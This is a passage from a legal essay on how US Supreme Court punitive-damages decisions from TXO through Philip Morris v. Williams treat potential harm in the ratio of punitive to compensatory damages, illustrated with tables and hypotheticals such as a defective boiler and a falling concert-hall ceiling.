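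Stevens had been less definite in 1993, when he said only that the award would not shock him even if the lost royalties were worth closer to $4 million, $2 million "or even $1 million". *Gore* quotes that sentence in a footnote to support the 10 to 1 figure, which is the $10 million award divided by $1 million, the lowest of his examples. But neither the jury nor the plurality had found that at least $1 million was at stake. Stevens had used the examples to show that the exact value did not matter much, but in *Gore* he treated the lowest one as a minimum.

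In *TXO*, potential harm was a reason not to be alarmed by a very high ratio. In *Gore*, the Court divided the *TXO* punitive award by potential harm, which gave a much lower ratio that courts could compare with the ratios in other cases. A plaintiff with a small loss and a large punitive award now had a strong reason to argue for a bigger denominator, instead of asking the court to excuse the ratio.

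*Gore* also gave potential harm more authority. Stevens wrote that "we relied on" it in *TXO*, although only three justices had, and he was the only one of them in the *Gore* majority. The other four accepted his account by joining the opinion. Justices O'Connor and Souter had dissented in *TXO*, and Breyer had not yet been on the Court. Justice Kennedy had not joined the part of *TXO* containing that reasoning, according to the Court's list of who joined which parts.

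The opinion is still less exact than the 10 to 1 figure makes it seem. Stevens first described the second guidepost as a comparison with "the harm or potential harm suffered by Dr. Gore". Five pages later, he called it the ratio to "the actual harm inflicted on the plaintiff", and on the next page he quoted "likely to result". He also repeated that no simple formula marks the constitutional limit, "even one that compares actual and potential damages to the punitive award". A lower court could fairly conclude that it had to consider potential harm in a suitable case, but not that every award with a low ratio was constitutional.

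### Why potential harm did not help Gore

Stevens found "no suggestion" that Gore or any other BMW buyer was "threatened with any additional potential harm". The repainting had not affected the car's performance or safety. If BMW had instead hidden a botched brake repair that reduced the car's value by the same $4,000, a court could have considered the crash that the repair might have caused.

The only possible future loss was to the car's appearance. The majority assumed BMW knew, or should have known, that the appearance of repainted cars would deteriorate faster than that of other cars. But the $4,000 was an estimate of how much the repainting reduced the car's value, and that reduction presumably already reflected buyers' expectation that the finish would wear badly. Adding the later deterioration would probably have counted the same loss twice.

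TXO's test would not have helped Gore either. If BMW's policy of silence counts as a plan, it had already succeeded when Gore bought the car as new and paid the full price. The harm from a successful plan was therefore the same $4,000 the jury had awarded him.

In a footnote, Stevens considered whether other buyers' losses could justify the award. He wrote that even if each of the 14 repainted cars in Alabama had lost about $4,000 in value, the award was still 35 times the buyers' total loss (more precisely, nearly 36 times). The other buyers were outside the lawsuit, and their losses were actual rather than potential. Because Stevens introduced these losses with "even assuming", the footnote does not establish that a court may count them. The table shows how the ratio would change if a court could count them, and if it could also count the sales in other states.

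| Loss counted, at $4,000 a car | Amount | Ratio for the $2 million award |
|---|---|---|
| Gore's car | $4,000 | 500 to 1 |
| 14 cars sold in Alabama | $56,000 | about 36 to 1 |
| 983 cars sold nationwide | $3.93 million | about 0.5 to 1 |

The majority did not allow Alabama to use the bottom row, which makes the award look modest. A state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place and did not affect the state's residents. The only evidence indicated that about 60 percent of the repainted cars had gone to states where failing to disclose the repair was not an unfair trade practice.

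Counting future sales would not have helped Gore much either. To bring the ratio down to 10 to 1, he would have needed $200,000 of harm, or 50 cars. BMW had sold only 14 such cars in Alabama since 1983, so at that pace another 36 would have taken around two decades. BMW had also taken steps before the judgment to stop selling repainted cars in Alabama, and it adopted full disclosure nationwide within days of the $4 million verdict. Breyer found no significant evidence that the conduct would happen again.

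Breyer also considered an economic argument for large awards. Wrongdoers often avoid being sued, so a jury might estimate the total harm, divide it by the number of lawsuits likely to succeed, and add generous legal costs. Gore and Yates had both won their cases, so if nobody else in Alabama was likely to sue, dividing the total harm of $56,000 by two gives $28,000 each before costs. The probability in this approach is the chance that a wrongdoer will have to pay for harm he has caused, so it does not cover harm that never happened.

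A court can also punish a dangerous act by allowing a higher ratio, without counting potential harm in the denominator. Stevens wrote that a low compensatory award may support a higher ratio if "a particularly egregious act has resulted in only a small amount of economic ...". He allowed the same where an injury is hard to detect or a non-economic harm is hard to value. A near miss could fit the first exception if the conduct was egregious enough. But Stevens did not say how much higher the ratio could go, and BMW's failure to disclose a paint job was not egregious.

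### If the plan had succeeded, or if harm was likely

Under *TXO*, potential harm is what the victim would have lost if the defendant's plan had succeeded, however unlikely success was. A hopeless scheme to take $5 million therefore counts for as much as one that was almost certain to work. *Gore*'s phrase "likely to result" seems to make the chance of success matter.

Stevens's opinion gives good evidence that he did not mean to require that the harm be probable. He quoted "likely to result" and then, in a sentence beginning "Thus", described how the Court in *TXO* had counted the harm that a successful plan would have caused. He evidently saw this as an application of the phrase. He did not mention TXO's chance of success, which was probably poor in court. If "likely" meant more likely than not, the royalties might not have counted, which would have left the ratio at 526 to 1.

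The 10 to 1 figure is not quite conclusive, though. It requires a harm of at least $1 million, and the plaintiffs estimated the full loss at $5 million to $8.3 million. The expected harm would therefore reach $1 million if the scheme had at least a 12 to 20 percent chance of working, depending on the estimate. A settlement might have made the chance that high. But the justices did not estimate that chance, so it is more natural to read *Gore* as using the full loss.

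The main counterargument is that "likely" is an odd word for anything that could conceivably happen. Alabama's original wording, harm that "is likely to occur", is even harder to read that broadly. Fair notice also favours requiring that the harm be probable, because a defendant can foresee the probable results of his conduct much more easily than a freak disaster.

Deterrence gives another reason to take account of the odds. Breyer warned that if damages are too large, companies will spend more on preventing a harm than the harm costs. The contractor's defective boiler had a one-in-ten chance of burning down a $500,000 house. If he has to pay $500,000 every time such a boiler catches fire, whether or not the house burns down, he will pay about ten times the average loss. The ratio only limits what a jury may award, so a larger denominator does not require an award that large, but it does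 make one easier to defend.

A court that requires probability must also decide how to use it. "Likely" most naturally sets a threshold, so that a probable harm counts in full and an improbable one does not count. Expected harm instead weights each harm by its probability, with no cut-off. The table compares the methods for the $500,000 house. It assumes that "likely" means more likely than not, a definition that does not come from *Gore*.

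| Chance of losing the house | Full loss, whatever the odds | Full loss, only if likely | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | $500,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 percent | $500,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 0.1 percent | $500,000 | $0 | $500 |

The threshold is harsher on plaintiffs than expected harm is when the danger is rare. It also produces a sudden jump, because a possible $500,000 loss adds its full amount to the denominator at a 51 percent chance and nothing at 49 percent. That makes it a poor method for dangerous conduct, although it fits the words "likely to result" better than multiplication does. None of the opinions in *Haslip* or *Gore* multiplies a possible loss by its probability.

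The Alabama judges may also have meant simply future and past harm, rather than narrow escapes, when they paired harm that "is likely to occur" with harm that "actually has occurred". A worker who has breathed in a toxic dust may be likely to fall ill later, and a company that has cheated one customer may be likely to cheat others. Breyer seems to have read the phrase this way, because he looked for evidence of "past, present, or likely future harm" and then for signs of repetition. Blackmun, too, included "the likelihood of its recurrence" among the things that Alabama could consider about a wrong. On this reading, a failed scheme adds no likely harm unless the defendant is likely to try again. This is probably closest to what the Alabama court meant, but it does not fit *TXO*, where Stevens counted royalties that the plaintiffs were no longer in danger of losing.

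In *Gore*, Stevens quoted one wording and explained *TXO* with the other, without choosing between them. He would have reached the same result with either, because BMW's buyers faced no further harm. Later courts that had to apply potential harm could therefore cite *Gore* for both wordings.

For a deliberate scheme, courts have good reason to follow *TXO* and count the whole sum the defendant was after. But the test makes little sense for someone who was merely reckless. The contractor planned to save money on a cheap boiler and hoped nothing would go wrong. If his plan had succeeded, there would have been no fire, and the potential harm would be zero. "Likely to result" fits his case better because it depends on the consequences of his conduct rather than his aims, but a one-in-ten danger is not likely in the ordinary sense. The man who fires into a crowd had no plan to hurt anyone either,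 and under this wording a court could count the deaths he risked only if it found that his shots would probably have killed someone.

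## State Farm v. Campbell (2003): potential harm and the single-digit ratio

The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell et al.* (2003) had spent a year and a half afraid of losing much of what they owned, whereas Dr. Gore was never in danger of losing more than the $4,000 the jury awarded him.

In 1981, Curtis Campbell, driving with his wife, Inez, pulled out to pass six vans on a two-lane highway in Cache County, Utah. Todd Ospital, coming the other way, swerved onto the shoulder to avoid him, lost control and hit a vehicle driven by Robert Slusher. Ospital died, Slusher was permanently disabled, and the Campbells were unhurt.

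Investigators and witnesses soon agreed that Campbell had caused the crash. His State Farm policy covered $50,000, or $25,000 for each claimant, and Slusher and Ospital's estate offered to settle for that amount. State Farm refused and took the case to trial. It told the Campbells that their assets were safe and they did not need their own lawyer. Its employees also altered records to make Campbell look less to blame. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg described a manager telling the claims adjuster to write that Ospital had been speeding to see a pregnant girlfriend, who did not exist.

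The jury found Campbell entirely at fault, and the judgment came to $185,849, which was $135,849 more than his policy covered. State Farm at first refused to pay the excess or to post the bond that Campbell needed to appeal. Its lawyer told Campbell and his wife, "You may want to put for sale signs on your property".

In late 1984, Slusher and Ospital's estate agreed not to collect from the Campbells. In return, the Campbells would sue State Farm for bad faith, use the crash victims' lawyers, and hand over 90 percent of anything they won. State Farm paid the whole judgment after Campbell lost his appeal in 1989, but the Campbells sued anyway.

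State Farm told the jury that going to trial had been an honest mistake. The Campbells replied with evidence of a nationwide scheme to cap payouts, drawn from more than 20 years of State Farm's business practices. The jury awarded them $2.6 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these to $1 million and $25 million, but the Utah Supreme Court restored the $145 million punitive award.

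### Single digits, with exceptions

In April 2003, the justices struck down the $145 million award by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, who had not joined the plurality's reasoning about potential harm in *TXO*, wrote for the majority and called the case "neither close nor difficult".

Kennedy described the second guidepost as the disparity between the punitive award and "the actual or potential harm suffered by the plaintiff". He again mentioned "harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff" when he declined to set a fixed maximum ratio. But a few lines later he wrote that few awards would survive in practice if they exceeded, "to a significant degree", a "single-digit ratio between punitive and compensatory damages". He did not explain why this comparison left out potential harm.

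Kennedy qualified the single-digit remark in several ways. The words "to a significant degree" allow a ratio slightly above nine. He called the 4 to 1 ratio in *Haslip*, and the old statutes providing for double, treble and quadruple damages, instructive but not binding. He also kept *Gore*'s exceptions, which allow a higher ratio when an especially egregious act causes little economic loss, or when an injury is hard to detect or value.

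Kennedy also wrote that when compensatory damages are substantial, due process may allow no more than an equal amount in punitive damages. He thought the Campbells' case probably justified an award of about that size. Their $1 million in compensatory damages was for emotional distress, much of it caused by outrage and humiliation, so it probably already included some punishment.

Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented for the reason they had given in *TXO*. Justice Ginsburg, also dissenting, wrote that a legislature could reasonably adopt single-digit and 1 to 1 benchmarks, but that they seemed to her "boldly out of order" coming from the Court.

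### The harm the Court divided by

The Court compared the $145 million punitive award with the Campbells' actual harm, which it measured by the reduced compensatory award of $1 million, and got a ratio of 145 to 1. Kennedy called the $1 million "complete compensation" and added that the Campbells had suffered only minor economic injuries, because State Farm had paid the excess verdict before they sued. He did not estimate what they might have lost if State Farm had not paid.

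The obvious candidate for potential harm is the $135,849 that the policy did not cover. Adding it to the $1 million lowers the ratio only to about 128 to 1. To reach 9 to 1, the Campbells would have needed about $15 million of potential harm, more than a hundred times the uncovered amount. Even the trial judge's $25 million award would have had a ratio of 22 to 1 with that amount included.

The $1 million already compensated the Campbells for living under the threat of losing their property, but adding the potential loss to it is not quite double counting, because a jury could have compensated them for both the money and the distress if they had been forced to sell. But a court that followed *TXO* more literally would divide by the potential loss alone, as *Gore* did to get 10 to 1 for *TXO*. That would give a ratio of about 1,067 to 1, which is worse for the Campbells than ignoring potential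 harm.

The facts also fit *Gore*'s "likely to result" wording better than its "if the plan had succeeded" wording. An excess judgment was clearly likely, since Kennedy accepted that State Farm had disregarded a "near-certain probability" of one. It is less clear what the Campbells would have lost if the plan had succeeded. If State Farm had won its gamble at trial, Campbell would have owed nothing. The plan threatened his savings only if it included leaving him to pay the excess after a loss.

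The Utah Supreme Court reconsidered the denominator on remand. Writing for the court in *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*, Nehring (2004) refused to add the excess or the Campbells' legal fees. Counting everything would have produced a denominator of $1,939,518.10 and a ratio of about 75 to 1. He doubted that this would have changed the U.S. Supreme Court's analysis, but he thought its opinion ruled out any figure other than the $1 million. He added only $2,086.75 in special damages, because both sides agreed that it belonged in the total.

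State Farm argued that the punitive award could not exceed the compensation. Nehring read Kennedy's remark about a 1 to 1 ratio as "words of prediction, not direction" and chose 9 to 1, which came to $9,018,780.75. He considered conduct that causes $1 million of distress markedly worse than conduct that causes $1 million of economic loss. In October 2004, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear State Farm's appeal, which left the award in place without approving the reasoning.

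The excess, which had made little difference at 145 to 1, would have mattered at 9 to 1. The table shows how each denominator changes the original ratio and the largest award allowed under a 9 to 1 limit.

| Harm counted | Amount | Ratio for $145 million | Largest award at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $1,000,000 | 145 to 1 | $9.0 million |
| Compensatory damages and the excess | $1,135,849 | about 128 to 1 | $10.2 million |
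| Those two, special damages and legal fees | $1,939,518 | about 75 to 1 | $17.5 million |
| The excess alone | $135,849 | about 1,067 to 1 | $1.2 million |

### Punished in one case out of 50,000

The Utah Supreme Court had defended the $145 million partly on the ground that State Farm would rarely be caught. Trial testimony indicated that, because the company acted in secret, it would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. State Farm did not contest that figure in the Utah Supreme Court.

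The argument applies the reasoning about unpunished wrongs that Breyer had considered in *Gore* to a much smaller chance of having to pay. A company that pays for one wrong in 50,000 would have to pay 50,000 times the harm. Applied to the Campbells' $1 million, the multiplier gives $50 billion, close to the $54.75 billion in assets that the trial judge found State Farm had in 1995. But few customers can have suffered as much as the Campbells did. At that multiplier, the jury's $145 million award would be about right if State Farm did an average of $2,900 of harm in each case.

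Kennedy did not dispute the testimony or the arithmetic, but he wrote that the argument, combined with references to State Farm's wealth, "had little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells". He saw both points as attempts to justify departing from the established limits on punitive damages. He also rejected the view of the trial judge and the Utah Supreme Court that the harm was minor to each individual but massive in total. Under due process, a court could not decide other people's hypothetical claims in the Campbells' lawsuit, because those people could later sue and win punitive damages of their own.

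This is in tension with the exception for injuries that are hard to detect, which Kennedy had repeated two pages earlier. That exception seems to exist because some wrongs usually escape punishment. The best way to reconcile the two is probably that the Campbells' own injury was easy to detect. They knew about it as soon as the lawyer told them to sell their property, while State Farm had hidden its treatment of other customers. On that view, a low chance of detection can still support a somewhat higher ratio when the plaintiff's own injury was hidden, but it cannot support a multiplier of thousands.

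As in Breyer's calculation, the one-in-50,000 figure is the chance of paying for harm already done. A lower figure makes the award larger, whereas a lower chance of harm occurring would make the expected harm smaller.

The contractor with the defective boiler exposed the owner to an expected harm of $50,000. If only one such contractor in ten has to pay, a court concerned only with deterrence would multiply the $50,000 by ten, which brings it back to $500,000. After *Campbell*, the owner can still argue that the $50,000 is potential harm to a plaintiff. He will have much more trouble justifying the multiplier, because it makes what this contractor pays this owner depend on what happened in other cases.

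Kennedy's phrase "actual harm" could be read as excluding the $50,000 too. But he was answering an argument about unpunished wrongs, and nobody had asked him to estimate the chance that the Campbells would lose their property. *Campbell* therefore gives little guidance on whether courts should discount potential harm because it was unlikely to occur. But it suggests that an award based on probabilities must start with what the individual plaintiff stood to lose. A calculation that starts with the total harm the defendant's conduct caused to society looks much more like the argument the Court rejected.

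### Did Campbell narrow TXO?

The Court's calculation supports a narrow reading, because it left out a plausible potential loss that the Court had in front of it. Kennedy also expressed the single-digit limit as a comparison with compensatory damages. Justice Sykes made a similar argument later in 2003, dissenting from a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that used potential harm to reach a single-digit ratio. She thought that approach "directly at odds with *Campbell*", because the U.S. Supreme Court had used the compensation in the bad-faith lawsuit and not the damages from the car crash.

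Goldman and Levin quoted her with approval in *State Farm at Three*. They reviewed 199 post-*Campbell* decisions and accused several courts of adopting "dubious notions of 'potential harm'" to get under the single-digit limit. Both worked for a law firm that had represented BMW in *Gore* and filed a brief for the Chamber of Commerce in *Campbell*, so they had a professional interest in keeping the harm side of the ratio small. Their complaint still has some force, because the ratio no longer limits anything if a judge may add any loss he can imagine.

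But Kennedy twice included potential harm when he stated the test, and he cited *TXO* without criticising it. He did not need to calculate the potential loss, because a ratio of 128 to 1 would have failed as surely as 145 to 1. Stevens, Rehnquist and O'Connor, who had all accepted in *TXO* that potential harm could count, joined his opinion in full. It would be odd for them to abandon that idea without saying so. The California Supreme Court later treated the single-digit limit as a presumption about "actual or potential" damages, which is the most natural way to reconcile Kennedy's statements.

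Kennedy's silence on potential harm is not strong evidence that he rejected it. Utah's judges had compared the case with *TXO*, citing the potential for large harm, but they relied on State Farm's wealth, its secrecy, its failure to report an earlier punitive award to headquarters, and the number of other customers affected. None of these facts measures what the Campbells themselves nearly lost. Nehring's refusal to change the denominator is not strong evidence either, because he was carrying out the justices' instructions in the same case.

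Kennedy's emphasis on State Farm's eventual payment is harder to reconcile with the broad reading. In *TXO*, Alliance had also escaped the loss by the time of the verdict, and Stevens counted it anyway. One possible distinction is that Alliance defeated TXO's scheme, while State Farm removed the danger itself, and a court might want to reward a defendant for doing that. But about five years before State Farm paid, the crash victims, Slusher and Ospital's estate, had agreed not to collect from the Campbells, who owed their relief mainly to that agreement. In *Benson v. Frederick*, the flogging case that O'Connor cited in *TXO*, the defendant got no credit for his drummers' mercy. By the same reasoning, State Farm deserved little credit for the crash victims' agreement.

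On balance, *Campbell* preserved the principle that a court may count a loss the plaintiff narrowly escaped, but it weakened other parts of *TXO*. Stevens had relied on TXO's wealth, its schemes in other states and the danger to other victims, as well as the royalties Alliance stood to lose. Kennedy held that wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award, and he restricted the use of conduct in other states. Ginsburg noted that *TXO* had treated both as ordinary considerations, and wondered how far the new decision would unsettle that law. After *Campbell*, a plaintiff like Alliance would depend far more on the value of the royalties.

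### Why plaintiffs now fight over the denominator

*Gore* had already given plaintiffs with small losses a reason to argue for a bigger denominator. *Campbell* made that argument their main way to save a large award. If *TXO* had come after *Campbell*, the $10 million award would have been very hard to uphold unless the court counted the royalties as potential harm.

Lower courts quickly began applying the single-digit remark. The Federalist Society's *New Limit on Punitive Damages?* (2004), an early survey of state decisions, describes some courts as ready to approve any award below 10 to 1, or to cut larger awards until they fit, even though Kennedy had declined to draw a line. Goldman and Levin noticed that, oddly, judges often reduced awards of 10 to 1 or more to about 4 to 1 but left awards of 7 or 8 to 1 alone. Suppose a jury awards $200,000 in compensation and $2.6 million in punitive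 damages, a ratio of 13 to 1. Counting another $100,000 of potential harm lowers the ratio to about 8.7 to 1, and the court may then leave the award alone instead of cutting it to about $800,000.

Campbell also allows a higher ratio when an egregious act causes little loss, but this exception mostly helps plaintiffs whose loss is very small. Goldman and Levin counted 40 decisions with compensatory damages below $25,000, and courts upheld a ratio of at least ten in 15 of them. Courts did so in only 4 of 67 decisions where the compensation or potential harm was between $100,000 and $499,999, and in 3 of 70 above that range.

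Adding potential harm to the denominator also carries a risk for the plaintiff. Kennedy suggested a limit of 1 to 1 when compensatory damages are substantial, and the Campbells' $1 million counted as substantial. A defendant facing $5 million of potential harm could argue that this harm is substantial too, so the punitive award should not exceed $5 million. The plaintiff can reply that Kennedy meant compensation people actually receive. A plaintiff who received $19,000 has not been paid $5 million, even if he nearly lost that much.

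## Philip Morris v. Williams (2007): whose potential harm counts

*Campbell* left courts unsure whether a jury could punish a company for hurting other people in the same way it had hurt the plaintiff. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). Jesse Williams of Portland, Oregon, smoked two packs of cigarettes a day and died of lung cancer. His widow, Mayola, sued Philip Morris for negligence and fraud, claiming that its false assurances had led him to believe smoking was safe.

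According to the Congressional Research Service, the jury found Williams half responsible for his own illness on the negligence claim and awarded no punitive damages, but it awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages on the fraud claim. Compensatory damages were about $821,000, of which only $21,485.80 was for economic loss. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was therefore about 97 to 1. An Oregon statute limited the non-economic part to $500,000, which would raise the ratio to about 152 to 1.

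Mayola Williams's lawyer asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over the previous 40 years. In *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams*, Colby (2008) thinks the jury did what the lawyer asked, and shows that such appeals were common at the time. In 2002, a California jury awarded a single smoker $850,000 in compensation and $28 billion in punitive damages, a ratio of about 33,000 to 1. The smoker's lawyer had told the jury that cigarettes killed about as many Californians every 30 days as had died in the Twin Towers. Colby thinks no rational legal system could impose $28 billion for harming one person, but he does not think the sum is necessarily unreasonable as punishment for harming millions.

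The Oregon trial judge cut the award against Philip Morris to $32 million, but the state's higher courts restored the full amount. In 2006, the Oregon Supreme Court considered some potential harm to Williams himself, who had died soon after his diagnosis. If he had lived longer, his economic loss might have been more than ten times as large. Multiplying his actual economic loss by ten lowers the ratio only to about 78 to 1, and the court conceded that the ratio was unreasonable. It upheld the award anyway because it considered the fraud extremely reprehensible and comparable to manslaughter.

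Counting the harm to other smokers would have changed the ratio far more. If each victim's harm was worth $821,000, a court would have had to count only 11 victims, including Williams, to bring the ratio below 9 to 1.

### Why a jury may not punish for harm to nonparties

In February 2007, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the Oregon judgment by five votes to four. Justice Breyer wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kennedy, Souter and Alito. He held that the Due Process Clause forbids a state to use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring nonparties, whom he called "strangers to the litigation". The justices did not decide whether the $79.5 million award was excessive.

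Breyer's first reason was that a defendant cannot defend itself against people who are not in court. Philip Morris might have shown that another smoker knew the dangers or had never relied on the company's statements. The concern was realistic because, on the negligence claim, the jury had blamed Williams himself for half of the harm.

Breyer also worried about speculation, because the trial would probably not establish how many other victims there were, how badly they were hurt, or in what circumstances. He wrote that punishing a defendant for their injuries would add a "near standardless dimension" to punitive damages, a phrase that Reason's *Real Damages for Imaginary Plaintiffs* quotes with approval.

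Philip Morris also objected that plaintiffs could keep suing until one jury punished it for harm to everyone, even if many earlier juries had rejected the same claim. Mayola Williams answered that Oregon law already told juries to consider other punitive awards for the same misconduct. According to the Congressional Research Service, some justices seemed inclined at oral argument to leave that problem until a second lawsuit raised it.

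Colby supports the result but thinks Breyer's reasons are inadequate and inconsistent. His own argument starts from the protections the Constitution gives criminal defendants, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt and the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence. He thinks civil defendants can do without these protections as long as punitive damages punish only the private wrong to the plaintiff, which he says was their historical role. When a jury uses punitive damages to punish a wrong to society, he argues, it does what criminal law does but without those protections.

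This is a stronger argument than Breyer's, because better evidence would not overcome it. A plaintiff who could prove exactly how many smokers had died, and that each had believed the company, would largely meet Breyer's concerns but would still be asking a civil jury to punish a public wrong. Colby would let states create a separate kind of damages, above compensation, to make companies bear the full cost of their conduct. He does not regard such damages as punishment, so he thinks *Williams* would not forbid them.

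### "Harm potentially caused the plaintiff"

The holding concerns injuries a defendant has inflicted on nonparties. The smokers the lawyer mentioned had already fallen ill or died, so the case did not require the justices to consider harm that could have happened but didn't. But Breyer still had to address the Court's earlier statements about potential harm, because Mayola Williams had argued that juries traditionally considered both actual and potential injuries to other people.

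He accepted that a court may judge whether a punitive award is reasonable in light of the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused. But he wrote that the potential harm at issue in the earlier cases, citing *Campbell* and *TXO*, was "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". According to commentary on JD Supra, a site where lawyers publish legal analysis, the passage excludes potential harm to nonparties, and it is hard to read any other way.

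Breyer was right about *Campbell*, where Kennedy mentioned only harm to the plaintiff when he stated the ratio guidepost. Breyer's reading fits *TXO* less well, because the plurality there also let the jury consider "possible harm to other victims" if similar behaviour went undeterred.

The two opinions are consistent on how to calculate the ratio. Stevens's dollar figures in *TXO* covered only the royalties that Alliance and Tug Fork stood to lose, so he left harm to other victims out of the denominator. He was also writing about people whom TXO or someone else might cheat in the future, and a state can want to deter future fraud without punishing anyone for past injuries to people outside the lawsuit.

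That does not quite remove the conflict. Stevens said in the same sentence that a jury could weigh the victim's loss and the danger to others in choosing the amount, and he did not say that the danger to others could affect only how blameworthy the conduct was. Breyer's statement that the Court had made the limit clear is therefore too strong. But only two other justices had joined Stevens's reasoning, so Breyer was free to depart from it. Only Kennedy and Souter in the *Williams* majority had heard *TXO*, and neither had endorsed the passage.

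A plaintiff could still argue that Breyer's discussion of potential harm was a side remark, since nobody in *Williams* had suffered a near miss. A defendant is also unlikely to pay twice for endangering people who escaped unharmed, because they usually have no claim, unlike smokers who fell ill and could bring their own lawsuits. But Breyer's other concerns apply at least as strongly, because a defendant cannot cross-examine people about injuries they never had, and the jury has to guess what those injuries would have been. A lower court would need a good reason to ignore a point that a majority opinion addressed so directly.

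### Risk to others and reprehensibility

Breyer agreed with Mayola Williams that harm to others can help show reprehensibility, the first guidepost. Troutman's *Bad Faith*, a law firm's summary, quotes his explanation that such evidence can show that the conduct "posed a substantial risk of harm to the general public". But the jury may not punish the defendant directly for the injuries to those other people.

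Under this rule, the risk to other people matters, and their injuries are only one way to prove it. An engineer's warning that a bridge might collapse could show that its owner had endangered hundreds of drivers, even if only one of them was hurt. At oral argument, Stevens described a defendant who aims a machine gun at a room full of people, and said the jury could punish him more harshly for the danger even if nobody was hurt. The majority's rule also allows this, at least when the jury is judging how bad the conduct was.

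Stevens dissented because he did not see how a jury could consider harm to others in judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but not punish the defendant for that harm. "This nuance eludes me," he wrote. He argued that jurors who increase an award because the defendant's conduct hurt other people are, by definition, punishing the defendant for hurting them. He thought jurors should be allowed to do this, because punitive damages are a penalty for public harm, whether caused or threatened. Oregon also took part of the award, which made it look even more like a public penalty. Stevens compared the case to a murder by bombing, where a killer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders deserves a harsher sentence than one who hurts only his intended victim.

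The bomb example is persuasive about what the killer deserves, but it also illustrates the majority's complaint. A prosecutor who wanted to punish the bomber for injuring bystanders would normally charge and prove those injuries. Mayola Williams's lawyer asked the jury to consider thousands of injuries that had not been proved individually.

Breyer addressed the practical difficulty with a procedural rule. As FindLaw summarises it, state courts cannot authorise procedures that create an unreasonable and unnecessary risk that jurors will confuse the two uses. If the evidence or the lawyers' arguments make that risk significant, a judge must protect against it when the defendant asks. States have some choice about how to do this, and the obvious method is a jury instruction.

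Justice Ginsburg, joined by Scalia and Thomas, accepted the distinction but thought the Oregon courts had respected it. She saw nothing in the evidence or the judge's instructions that invited the jury to consider harm to others for any purpose except reprehensibility. She also thought the instruction Philip Morris had requested would have confused the jurors. It would have let them consider the extent of harm to others in deciding what punishment was reasonable in relation to the harm to Williams, but barred them from punishing the company for its effect on others. This criticism of the wording is fair, and it suggests that the majority's rule is hard to explain. Thomas also dissented separately, repeating his view that the Constitution does not limit the size of punitive awards.

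Many commentators sided with Stevens on the distinction. Reason agreed that defendants should not pay for harm to absent victims but found Breyer's solution untenable. Chemerinsky's *Smoky Logic* (2007) called the decision an incoherent mess. Even Sheila Birnbaum, who had won *Campbell* for State Farm and welcomed the new ruling, told the New York Times that jurors would find it very hard to disregard what they had heard.

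Others thought careful jury instructions could work. Horvitz & Levy's *New Law Review Article on Philip Morris v. Williams* (2010) describes an article by Fordham law professor Benjamin Zipursky, who ranked the rule among the Court's most significant statements on punitive damages. He approved of California's model instructions on the subject and thought Ohio's were slightly better.

The distinction makes more sense as a limit on how jurors calculate an award than as an account of what they are thinking. Suppose a jury would award $500,000 against a company that endangered one person. If it raises the award to $800,000 because the company endangered a thousand, it has treated the conduct as worse. If it multiplies $500,000 by a thousand, for an award of $500 million, it has punished the company once for each person. Stevens is right that the extra $300,000 also responds to the danger to others,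 and no instruction can change that. But the first method keeps the award much closer to the plaintiff's own harm.

Philip Morris gained little from its victory. According to *Philip Morris USA v. Williams (U.S. Supreme Court)*, an account by the company's own lawyers, the Oregon Supreme Court again refused it relief, saying that two unrelated defects in the company's proposed instruction made the constitutional error harmless. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review that decision too but dismissed the case in March 2009, as SCOTUSblog's *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Williams* records. The $79.5 million award stood, and the justices never decided whether its 97-to-1 ratio was constitutional.

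### One plaintiff and 1,000 people in danger

A hypothetical shows how the rule affects the denominator. The owner of a concert hall knows that the bolts holding up the ceiling are defective and does nothing. During a concert attended by 1,000 people, one panel falls and injures a woman. Nobody else is hurt, and she sues alone. The jury awards her $100,000 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. There was a one in 100 chance that the whole ceiling would fall. If it had, some people would have died and others would have escaped with bruises, with an average loss of $1 million each.

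| Harm counted | Amount | Ratio for $5 million | Largest award at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual harm | $100,000 | 50 to 1 | $900,000 |
| Her own undiscounted potential harm | $1 million | 5 to 1 | $9 million |
| Expected harm to all 1,000 people | $10 million | 0.5 to 1 | $90 million |
| Undiscounted potential harm to all 1,000 people | $1 billion | 0.005 to 1 | $9 billion |

*Williams* rules out the last two rows because 999 of the 1,000 people are nonparties, and discounting the total for probability does not change that. A court could still use the second row if it is willing to count a loss that the owner risked but did not intend, and that row alone would save the jury's award. If the court requires expected harm, the woman's own share is only $10,000, and adding it to her actual harm lowers the ratio from 50 to 1 to about 45 to 1.

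The other 999 people can still affect the award through reprehensibility. Her lawyer can tell the jury that the hall was full and that the owner knew it, and the jury can punish him more harshly for that. But this does not increase the harm used to calculate the ratio. If the court uses her actual harm and a limit of 9 to 1, the danger to the audience may persuade it to allow the full $900,000. To keep the $5 million, she would need the exception for especially egregious acts that cause little economic loss. That would be difficult, since Goldman and Levin found that courts rarely upheld double-digit ratios at this level of harm.

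More injured plaintiffs would help her. If ceiling panels had injured ten people equally badly and all ten had sued together, their actual harm would be $1 million, and a total of $5 million in punitive damages would be only five times that. The people who went home unhurt normally can't join the suit because they have no injury to sue for. The owner's conduct endangered all 1,000 people equally, but the largest award a court will allow depends mostly on how many of them were injured.

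The problem grows with the size of the danger. In a hall with 10,000 seats, the owner's recklessness would threaten ten times as many people, but the woman's own potential harm would still be $1 million. Her share of the total would fall from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth, and in an AI catastrophe one plaintiff's share could be far smaller.

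## Lower-court cases on losses and dangers that never came about

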